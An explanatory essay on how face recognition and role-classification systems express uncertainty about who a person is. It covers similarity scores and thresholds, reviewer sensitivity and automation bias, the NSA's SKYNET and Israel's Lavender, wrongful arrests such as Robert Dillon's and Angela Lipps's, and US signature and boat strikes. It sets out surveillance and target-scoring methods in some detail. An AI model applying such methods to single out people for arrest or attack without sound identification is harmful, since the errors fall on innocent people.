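# How AI decision-support should present uncertainty about who a person is

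## What is a machine claiming when it says who someone is?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Police forces use such systems to identify people in photographs. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use them to search phone records, images and other surveillance data for people to watch, arrest or kill. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes military examples including the US Maven Smart System, which helps commanders identify targets, and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender. A target-generation system searches data and proposes people or places to attack, as Gospel and Lavender reportedly do.

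Any of these outputs could be wrong, and the person who acts on them usually cannot see how likely that is. A photograph may be blurred, the database may not contain the person sought, and a phone may have passed to someone else since yesterday. If the screen makes the result look more certain than the evidence justifies, an officer may arrest, or a commander may strike, the wrong person. Work on the problem draws on biometrics (automatic recognition of people from their bodies), statistics, the psychology of how people take advice from machines, and the law of arrest and of war.

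### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose an analyst reads on his screen that a courier for an armed group is in a certain house. That sentence may combine three claims, each with its own evidence. The first is a claim of identity, that the face in a picture belongs to a particular named man. When a machine produces this claim by comparing images, the result is called a face match. The second is a role classification, that the man belongs to a category such as courier or militant, whether or not anyone knows his name. The third is a claim of presence, that the person wanted is the one in this house, or holding this phone, right now.

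Any of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. The camera may correctly name a man who has nothing to do with the armed group. Analysts may be right about a courier's name and work, but the phone they are following may be in his brother's pocket. Or the file on the courier may be accurate, but the man at the checkpoint only looks like him. Classifying someone's role does not require a name, which makes signature strikes possible. These are attacks on unidentified people chosen for their behaviour or associations.

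In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin, a doctoral fellow at Leiden University, distinguishes identity from role. Face recognition can establish who somebody is, but not whether he is a civilian or a fighter who is out of the fight, and whether the law of war allows an attack on him depends on that. She adds that if the software matches a civilian to a known militant and that match feeds a targeting system, the mistake about his identity becomes a mistake about his role. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that a mobile phone is a poor indicator of where its owner is, because people in a war zone change numbers and devices, and that neither cell-tower triangulation nor GPS alone locates a phone precisely enough for an attack. It says the Israeli military uses one program, Lavender, to rate people for suspected membership of an armed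 group, and another, "Where's Daddy?", to alert operators when a marked person enters a given place.

The claims also differ in what would settle them. Whether two photographs show the same man is a matter of fact, which a fingerprint or an alibi can often settle. A claim of presence is just as factual but goes out of date within minutes. A claim about someone's role depends partly on how somebody defines the category, so a person can go from "not a member" to "member" without having done anything if the definition is widened. Andersin cites insiders who said that the Israeli military loosened its criteria for who counted as a Hamas operative, which brought in police and civil defence workers.

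### A face search, step by step

An investigator starts with an image of the unknown person, called a probe, such as a frame from a shop camera. Software finds the face, straightens it and shrinks it. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) gives typical sizes of 112 by 112 to 256 by 256 pixels. That is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs, so a small scar or mole that a human examiner would use may not affect the software's result.

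A neural network then turns the pixels into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, each labelled with the right identity, until two pictures of one person yield similar lists and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. To compare two templates, the software treats each as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. As Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, explain, the similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

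similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

A similarity score measures how alike two images are to one algorithm. It is not the probability that they show the same person, though it is easily misread as one. The National Academies note that there is no standard scale. Some developers use 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and others use 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3. Mueller and colleagues worked with an algorithm whose scores ran from −0.1 to 1 and which counted anything above 0.3 as a match. To make the display easier to follow, they stretched the scale so that the threshold fell at 0.5. A raw score of 0.65 would then appear as 0.75, although the evidence had not changed. Turning a score into a reliable probability requires a separate step, calibration, which uses results from cases with known answers. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a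 bad photograph of the right person can score as low as a good photograph of the wrong one.

The next step depends on the number of comparisons. In a one-to-one comparison, or verification, the software checks a face against a single reference, as at a passport gate. If the score passes the threshold, the gate opens. In a one-to-many comparison, or identification, the software checks the face against a gallery of known people. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, note that identification needs a higher threshold to give the same protection against error. An algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in every 100,000 will hardly ever let an impostor through a passport gate. At the same threshold, a search of a gallery of 180,000 images would wrongly match about two strangers on average.

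Raising the threshold makes a search more likely to miss someone who is in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the UK's Police National Database, used a gallery of about that size and mostly good photographs. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. With the threshold at 0.9, searches for people not in the gallery correctly returned nobody, but the success rate for people who were in it fell to 91.9 per cent.

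Police investigations mostly don't use a threshold. According to the National Academies, the system returns the most similar faces in the gallery, in order, up to a limit set by policy. The laboratory's test assumed as many as 200. If the person in the picture is not in the gallery, the software still fills the candidate list with other people, and the one at the top is only the most similar of them. On its own, the system has a false positive rate of 100 per cent in searches for people who are not in the gallery, so avoiding a false match depends on the reviewer, the person who checks the output before anyone acts.

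The reviewer, who can accept one candidate or reject them all, does a different job from the software. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) uses "facial comparison" only for a trained person's examination of images for similarities and differences, and treats automated recognition as a way to narrow the set of candidates. The National Academies warn that, in practice, the reviewer may be untrained and rushed.

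Under best-practice guidance from the US Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security, police should treat a candidate only as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the US legal standard for an arrest. This caution makes sense because the software has found only that two images are alike, and the reviewer has judged only that they show the same person. No step of the search tested whether that person committed the crime.

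### A role classification, step by step

The fullest public description of a role classification comes from top-secret slides by the US National Security Agency (NSA) on a programme named SKYNET. The agency wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership in Pakistani phone records. It began with seven training examples, pairs of phone numbers and SIM-card identities that it attributed to couriers.

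It then described each phone by measurements of its behaviour, called features. One feature was the number of different cell towers a phone used, since the couriers travelled more than most people. *SKYNET* (2015), the American Civil Liberties Union's page on a second set of slides, quotes a summary that also mentions timing and "pattern-of-life" analysis, the study of a person's daily routine. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports 80 variables per phone user.

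To produce a score, the analysts first averaged the seven known couriers into one typical courier and measured how close every other phone came to it. They did better with a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees and pools their votes. To test it, they hid one of the seven, trained the classifier on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden courier. They also needed a cut-off, like the threshold in a face search. With the cut-off set to miss half the couriers, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones, compared with 20 per cent for the simple average. A looser cut-off would have caught more couriers but also wrongly flagged more of the other phones. Finally, they ran the classifier on about 55 million phones and ranked the results.

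The slides describe the goal as finding "different people using phones in similar ways", which is a fair description of what a role score can mean. The score measures resemblance to the examples, so it can be no better than they are, and the classifier had only seven to learn from. The analysts also assumed that random Pakistani phones belonged to nobody of interest, which is reasonable for most of the phones but was not verified for each. When they wanted more examples, they searched the agency's own reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so the labels already depended partly on the behaviour the classifier was supposed to discover. To test the ranking on the full population, they looked at how many phones near the top the agency was already targeting, but this only compares the ranking with earlier suspicions, which may be wrong. The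 classifier also scored phones, so applying a result to a man requires the further claim that he was with the phone.

Lavender seems to use a similar method. Human Rights Watch bases its account on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, which it believes describes either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. In this method, called positive unlabelled learning, the algorithm learns the characteristics of people the military already suspects, then looks for them in a large population whose status is unknown. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a target. Sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or changing phones repeatedly could raise a score, according to a book by the head of the unit concerned that Human Rights Watch cites. Israeli intelligence sources, cited by Fortune (2024), said that almost everyone in Gaza received a score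 from 1 to 100 and that the training data included some civil defence workers. If so, the classifier learned in part to find people who resemble civil defence workers. The military has acknowledged only a "database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

Developers of face recognition can train on thousands or millions of people whose identities they know, and check the results against those identities. Training and checking a system that identifies couriers is much harder, because nobody has a comparable collection of verified couriers.

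### False positives, false negatives and two reviewers

A false positive is a person wrongly reported as a match or as a member of a category. A false negative is a true match or member whom the system or the reviewer misses. In a police face search, each error can arise in two ways. The reviewer may pick a stranger because the person sought is not in the gallery, or may do so even though the right person is on the candidate list. The reviewer may miss the right person because the software left them off the list, or because the reviewer looked at them and rejected them. The National Academies observe that a false negative concerns one person and a false positive concerns two. The second person is someone in the gallery who may have been nowhere near the scene and who bears the consequences.

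The chance that a flagged person is the right one depends on both the test's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of the people searched who really are the person sought or belong to the category sought.

Reviewers can differ in how well they tell faces apart and in how readily they say "match" regardless of what they see. Signal detection theory measures each with a separate number. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 pairs of photographs that show the same person and 100 that show different people.

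| | Same-person pairs called "match" | Different-person pairs called "match" | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Ben finds more of the true matches and looks like the sharper of the two until one sees that he also names almost twice as many wrong people. Edakoth and colleagues give the standard formulas. Let H be the share of true matches that a reviewer calls a match, F the share of non-matches that he calls a match, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

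d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is about 2 for both, so Ben is no better than Anna at telling faces apart. His response bias, c, is negative, meaning he leans towards "match", while Anna leans neither way. If Ben kept his 93 hits and cut his wrong matches to 16, his sensitivity would rise to about 2.5, a real improvement in skill. Telling him to be more careful might only bring his bias into line with Anna's, without raising his sensitivity. Moving a machine's threshold likewise trades misses against false positives without changing the algorithm's ability to tell faces apart.

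### Too much trust and too little

A reviewer can also err through automation bias, which means following a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a detective drops a plausible suspect who did not appear on the candidate list. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a detective names the top candidate even though the ears are plainly different. Human Rights Watch attributes the bias partly to a belief that digital tools are more neutral than people.

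The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) takes the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for the two failures from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). A reviewer who rejects a correct "different people" result and trusts his own eye can send an innocent man to jail, just as a reviewer who accepts a wrong "match" can.

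People should agree with an accurate machine most of the time, so agreement alone does not prove automation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the stricter test of whether a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues add that people without automation bias are not necessarily averse to the machine's advice, so correcting either problem need not cause the other.

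Automation bias also differs from the response bias that separates Anna from Ben. Ben tends to say "match" even without a machine. A reviewer with automation bias tends to agree with the machine, whether its answer is "match" or "different", and his deference is how far that answer moves his judgement. The two biases are hard to tell apart in a police search without a threshold, because the software always returns candidates and never reports that the man is not in the gallery, so both biases lead to the same wrong name.

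## How have false face matches led to arrests?

In December 2023, a face search wrongly put Robert Dillon, who caught crabs for a living in Fort Myers, Florida, on a list of possible matches for a man wanted by police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. The man had tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him on 2 November. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped all the charges, and Dillon sued in June 2026.

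Most public information about the case comes from his side, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). His lawyers quote the investigating officer's notes and the warrant application, and those quotations should be easy to check. They allege other facts "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but cannot yet prove them. Good Morning America reports that the city's police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office said they could not comment.

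### What the 93 per cent was

The morning after the incident, an officer at the restaurant took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe he photographed the security footage on a computer screen, which adds glare and loses detail. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, who took over the investigation, sent images to neighbouring agencies and asked for help identifying the man. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on 15 December. According to O'Connell's notes, Walters had put the photos through a facial recognition program, and they "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

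The 93 was apparently a similarity score printed as a percentage, not a 93 per cent chance that Dillon was the culprit. There is no sign that anyone involved knew how often the software was right when it gave that score to such a poor picture, or whether the real culprit was in the gallery.

It is unclear which algorithm produced the match. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit, identified the system as FACES, a database of more than 38.5 million images run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, and named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. A month later, the lawyers dropped him from the suit and no longer named the system. Every algorithm has its own scale, so nobody can interpret a score of 93 without knowing which algorithm produced it.

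O'Connell also seems to have received one name without the rest of the candidate list. A score of 93 is stronger evidence if the next candidate scored 60 than if a dozen people scored above 90. The lawyers believe that Walters did not pass on the other scores or the number of candidates, and they found no indication that O'Connell asked for them.

### From a lead to a warrant

O'Connell called Dillon the same afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced that Dillon was the man. Dillon answered that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, but O'Connell repeated that he was convinced.

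In January O'Connell gathered two more pieces of evidence. Another officer showed the restaurant's manager a photo lineup of six people, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". O'Connell also asked for licence plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles. The cameras had not recorded either vehicle in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This evidence did not depend on Dillon's looks, and it made his involvement less likely, though it did not clear him because he could have come in someone else's car.

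The manager was busy that night and did not see or hear everything that passed between the man and the girl. She said she recognised him as a regular customer she had seen several times before. That is a fair reason to trust her memory of his face, but also a good reason to doubt that he was Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

The file then shows no activity for six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell applied for a warrant, citing the 93 per cent match and the lineup. He wrote that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", as though one identification confirmed the other. Dillon's lawyers allege that he left out the licence plate search, the phone call, the scar, the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Fort Myers and the state of the photographs. They say he also left out his department's policy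 of treating search results only as investigative leads. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, about two months after the arrest.

Other police agencies have criticized the use of face recognition as probable cause in this case. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the search, said that if an officer brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas sheriff's office said that results are never "matches" and that it was wrong to find probable cause solely because a photograph appeared in a search. It denies failing to train officers and, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), puts liability solely on the officer who made the decision.

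Both statements condemn an arrest based on a search alone, but O'Connell also had a lineup. His department's policy required action to rest on "the agency's own identity determination" but did not define that term. Dillon's lawyers, in attacking the policy, concede that an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough.

### Why a witness picks the lookalike

Police use a lineup to test a suspicion based on other evidence, such as a tip or a fingerprint. They place the suspect's photograph among fillers, photographs of people known to be innocent. An innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler.

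A face search undermines this test. The software searches a gallery of perhaps millions of photographs for the people who look most like the culprit, so an innocent suspect it finds is a lookalike. Dillon's lawyers add that police choose lineup fillers for their resemblance to the suspect, so the fillers will probably look less like the culprit than the suspect does. An honest witness may well then choose the innocent suspect because he looks the most like the culprit.

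Some invented numbers show how much this weakens a witness's identification. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the lineup. If they pick an innocent suspect who came from a tip 10 per cent of the time, a pick is six times as likely when the suspect is guilty as when he is innocent. A detective who was 50 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt before the lineup should now be about 86 per cent sure. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, a pick is only 1.2 times as likely when the suspect is guilty, and the same detective should be about 55 per cent sure, even if the witness sounds just as certain.

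This is one side's argument in a lawsuit, and the lawyers cite no experiment that measures the effect. They do report that in more than half of the 15 known US wrongful arrests from face searches, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. That fits the argument but is weak evidence of how often this happens, because a witness who rejects the lookalike may well prevent the arrest, leaving no case to count. Still, the reasoning follows from how the search and the lineup work, and it applies even when the witness and the police are careful. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a search result and a lineup.

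Detroit police have arrested at least three people after false face matches. They arrested Michael Oliver after a wrong search result and a lineup in 2019. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams and held him for about thirty hours, after software wrongly matched him to a suspected shoplifter and a lineup seemed to confirm the match. Williams sued in 2021 (Fortune, 2023), and the case settled for $300,000 in 2024, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). According to the same article, he claimed that the detective hid from the magistrate how unreliable the match was, but the settlement does not establish that this happened. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, also after a wrong search result and a lineup, more than two years after Williams's case made national news.

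### When officers compare the faces themselves

Some police forces have an officer, rather than a witness, compare the two pictures. The officer faces the same difficulty, since the software picked the second face because it looks like the first.

In June 2021, Kimberlee Williams was helping her daughter deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma when a gate check turned up a Maryland warrant in her name. A face search had flagged her as a possible match to a bank camera image of a woman making fraudulent withdrawals, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*. She had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail, including 23 days in Oklahoma, before prosecutors in three counties dropped their charges. The ACLU (2026) argues in a letter to Montgomery County's police chief that a face search followed only by a visual comparison can never justify an arrest. StateScoop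 reports the more serious allegation that investigators hid their use of the technology from the court when they applied for warrants. These claims come from administrative complaints the ACLU made in 2026 and remain allegations.

In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his parents' home in Southampton on 7 January 2026 over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 80 miles away. According to the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, police had found his picture on the Police National Database and thought it matched security footage of the burglar. Choudhury said he had been in Southampton for work meetings at the time of the burglary and offered to prove it, but the officers took him into custody anyway. He says the man in the footage was obviously younger and from a different Asian background, and that the officers who questioned him laughed at how little the two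 looked alike. Police released him without charge after more than nine hours.

Thames Valley Police apologised and denied racial profiling. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force wrote to Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But People of Color in Tech (2026) reports that the force has also said a human visual assessment was a deciding factor. Both explanations may be true, in which case the algorithm produced a false match and the person who should have caught the mistake accepted the match.

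Choudhury's mugshot was in the gallery only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police have now taken a second mugshot. He fears that the second one will lead to more false matches.

### The wrong photograph

In Angela Lipps's case, police may have searched for the wrong face. Cameras had filmed a woman using a fake identity card in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, ran the photo on a fake card through their own software, which suggested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a match. They shared the result with Fargo police. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*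 (2026) that his detectives had assumed West Fargo also searched the surveillance pictures.

The person carrying a fake card may not be the person in its photo. If the card showed Lipps's picture, the software matched the face correctly, and the mistake was concluding that she had been in the bank. In that case, even a perfect algorithm would have led to the same arrest. Lipps claims that anyone who had compared her with the woman in the footage would have seen differences in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

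US marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, so the face search alone does not explain the whole delay. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She says she had lost her home and car by then.

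In mid-March 2026 the Fargo department said it had used the right safeguards, but a week later Zibolski acknowledged several errors and banned his officers from using other departments' facial recognition. He apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Lipps sued for $10 million in September. Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski's admission establishes the mix-up over the photographs, but the parties still dispute whether the detective ignored evidence in Lipps's favour and whether the city failed to train him.

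### How many cases are there?

In the summer of 2026, Dillon's lawyers counted 15 known wrongful arrests from face searches in the United States. Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, had reported at least seven in an earlier commentary, and nearly all of those arrested were Black. The table gives some of the cases that Dillon's lawyers list.

| Person | Arrest | Check after the search | What else is known |
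|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | An officer compared the faces | Ten days in jail, though he had an alibi miles away |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Photo lineup | Three days in custody |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland, 2022 | An officer compared the faces | National press reported it eleven months later |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Photo lineup | Detroit's third known case |
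| Jalil Richardson | North Carolina, for Jacksonville police | Photo lineup | Nearly three months in jail; charges dropped in May 2026 |

Richardson's case involved the same sheriff's office that ran the search for Dillon.

The total may be too low. Dillon's lawyers do not name Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested him in Kentucky in 2024, and a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead in November, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If the lawyers did not count him, the total is at least 16.

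The true number is probably higher still, because a case becomes known only if somebody finds out that police used a face search. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that police and prosecutors rarely disclose this, and that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring them to. Choudhury learned of the search a week after his arrest, after he had filed a complaint. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public. Sometimes the police may not know either. According to the ACLU (2026), the detective in Williams's Anne Arundel County case worked from a corporate investigator's tip and would have learned that it came from facial recognition only by following it up. The count also misses people who cannot prove that the match was wrong, which may include someone who was at home alone on the night in question.

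The count does not give an error rate. FACES alone handled more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida, and nobody has published how many of them led to an arrest, rightly or wrongly. In the known cases, the errors were often avoidable. The Post's reporters concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the people in the cases the paper studied by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or, in one case, following up DNA and fingerprint evidence.

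### Where the doubt disappeared

The doubt about these matches mostly disappeared when one person passed the result to another, which can happen as early as the report of the search. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives searched FACES with a poor photograph of a man who had sold fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. The algorithm gave Willie Allen Lynch a low score, according to Dillon's lawyers, but an analyst still sent officers his photograph and criminal history and described him as the likely culprit. Lynch has always maintained that the match was false. No court has accepted this, whereas prosecutors accepted that Dillon was innocent. The analyst left the low score out of the report on Lynch. The sergeant in Dillon's case did pass on a score, which looked strong, but didn't explain what it meant. The officers who received these reports could not judge how good the matches were.

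More of the uncertainty can be lost when one agency passes a result to another. West Fargo's detectives never sought charges against Lipps over the fraud there because they did not have enough evidence against anyone. Fargo's detectives got her name from West Fargo's search and obtained a warrant.

When a witness or an officer then compares the faces, one piece of evidence can look like two. The prosecutor and judge who review the warrant application can weigh only what the officer has written down. Jacksonville Beach police have said that the decision to move a warrant request forward rests "solely" with the State Attorney's Office. But if Dillon's lawyers are right about the omissions, the judge never saw the evidence that would have cast doubt on the identification.

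The officers who make the arrest know even less. When Dillon and his wife protested that he had not been to Jacksonville Beach, the deputy at their door replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." After an arrest, the suspect has to prove the match wrong, often from a cell. A&E reports that Lipps, who had been in custody for more than five months, says she was released after a five-minute conversation with a detective about her bank records.

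## How have people been attacked on a wrong or missing identification?

Angela Lipps got out of jail by producing bank records, but people a military mistakenly targets in an air strike have no chance to present evidence. In some campaigns, the attackers have not known whom they were killing.

### Strikes on a pattern of behaviour

Until early 2008, Americans flying armed drones over Pakistan had to confirm that they had found a particular militant leader before they fired. President George W. Bush's administration then relaxed that rule, according to Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. Operators could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, as long as they judged the risk to civilians low. After Bush loosened the rules again that summer, one official summed them up as "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

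These were signature strikes, the signature being the behaviour that was supposed to give militants away. For years the government would not discuss them publicly, so most of what outsiders know about the signatures comes from officials talking to reporters, usually anonymously. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects their descriptions, including these:

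| Reported signature | Country | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Convoys resembling those of leaders on the run | Pakistan | US and Pakistani officials, 2008 |
| Unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound | Pakistan | Officials, 2010 |
| Travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound | Pakistan | US officials, 2011 |
| Large groups of armed men | Pakistan | A senior US intelligence official, 2012 |
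| "A male between the ages of 20 and 40" | Pakistan | Cameron Munter, former US ambassador, 2012 |
| A truck fitted out to attack the US embassy in Sanaa | Yemen | A senior administration official, 2013 |

Some of these signatures are much stronger evidence than others. Someone assembling a car bomb is dangerous whoever he is, so it hardly matters that nobody has identified him. Cooks, drivers and relatives may also travel to a compound. Being a man between 20 and 40 is no evidence at all. Officials told reporters that the intelligence was thorough and included days of drone surveillance. They also said that the rules for Yemen were stricter and usually required signs of a plot against Americans, but experts told ProPublica that some of the strikes there seemed to be aimed at local militants.

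Barack Obama inherited the practice. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whom Zenko cites, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see many men "associated with terrorist activity, but we don't necessarily know who they are". This classifies the men by role without identifying them. Obama replied that that wasn't good enough for him, but he let the strikes in Pakistan continue, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen too.

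In a strike on a named man, analysts can work out who he is and what he does months in advance, so on the day they mainly have to establish that he is there. In November 2002 the CIA killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, in Yemen. An NSA analyst who had listened to tapes of his voice for years had just heard him giving directions from the back seat of a car. The missile also killed four unknown Yemenis and an American citizen, Kemal Derwish, who the CIA did not know was in the car. Zenko counts this as the first signature strike. That stretches the term, since the CIA was aiming at al-Harithi, but it fits what happened to his passengers. An official said afterwards that the CIA would not have fired if the women in the group had been in the same car. The CIA knew nothing about most of the people it killed except that they were men sitting near al-Harithi.

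Mistakes are also easier to discover when a strike targets a named man, because he may turn up alive. A signature strike has no named target to check for. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Officials argued that people found near a senior al-Qaeda member are probably up to no good. The same assumption is then used both to choose whom to attack and to judge whether the attack was a mistake. An agency that counts this way would record few wrongly killed men, however many there were, so it could not use its records to learn which signatures correctly identified combatants.

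### Following the wrong car in Kabul

Even without a target-generation system, analysts can make a fatal mistake about one man they watch all day. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, expecting another attack, a US strike team followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team fired a missile at the car when he got home, killing him and nine other people, seven of them children.

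Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that November. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Once they thought they had found it, Ahmadi's errands looked like preparations for a bombing. The drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily miss it. He recommended, among other things, that strike teams adopt procedures to counter confirmation bias.

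Eight hours of watching can add little evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the team starts out 10 per cent sure that the driver is a bomber. It then sees him do five things, such as loading containers into the car, each of which a bomber would do with a probability of 90 per cent and an aid worker with a probability of 80 per cent. Each sighting multiplies the odds that he is a bomber by only 1.125. After all five, the team should be about 17 per cent sure, though the people watching may feel that they have confirmed their suspicion five times.

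### Boats

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says were smuggling drugs. Officials reportedly said they did not need to know who was on the boats. Published accounts give little detail about how analysts choose the boats and do not mention target-generation software.

Pentagon officials briefed members of the House of Representatives in late October 2025, after 14 boat strikes. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said afterwards that the officials did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. According to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, she was told that officials did not have to positively identify the people on a boat and needed only to show a connection to a group on the administration's list of designated terrorist organisations,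 or to an affiliate. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* quotes her as saying that the connection could be "as much as three hops away".

In intelligence work, a hop usually means one link in a chain of contacts. A man who phones a cartel member is one hop away, and the man's cousin is two. If everyone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, a single cartel member would have 50 people at one hop, about 2,500 at two and 125,000 at three. Real contacts overlap, so the true figures would be lower. Jacobs did not say what counted as a link or whether three hops was enough by itself. But if a chain of ordinary phone contacts is enough, many people in a small fishing town must be within three hops of somebody on the list.

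In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said of the people killed in boat strikes that "our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are". The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* reports that, according to seven government officials, the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Both could be true if Wilson was talking about the people's roles rather than their identities. She went on to say that the military's lawyers knew "these individuals are narcoterrorists", a claim that does not depend on knowing their names. Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, asked her to show Congress the intelligence. Wilson did not respond to The Intercept's questions about it.

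The government's legal argument helps explain why it thinks it doesn't need names. Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, reports that a classified Justice Department opinion treats the drugs themselves as the lawful military target, because selling them funds cartels with which the administration says the United States is in an armed conflict. If that is right, the military mainly has to be sure about the cargo and who profits from it. Yet the Pentagon reportedly also classes survivors in the water as "unprivileged belligerents", meaning fighters with no legal right to fight, which is a claim about the people. Many experts on the law of war, and members of Congress from both parties, reject the whole argument. They say the people on the boats are civilians, whom the military may not deliberately attack even if they are suspected criminals. One official who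 had read the opinion told Turse that the military had killed people even the opinion did not cover. Southern Command, which runs the campaign, replied that every target meets the opinion's criteria.

Three people had survived the strikes by the time of the October briefing. Jacobs said officials told her that they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they could not meet the burden of proof. No court tested the evidence for that strike. It may have been weak, or it may have been good but secret. Some of the officials who spoke to The Intercept suspected that the administration did not want to expose its sources over people it considered unimportant.

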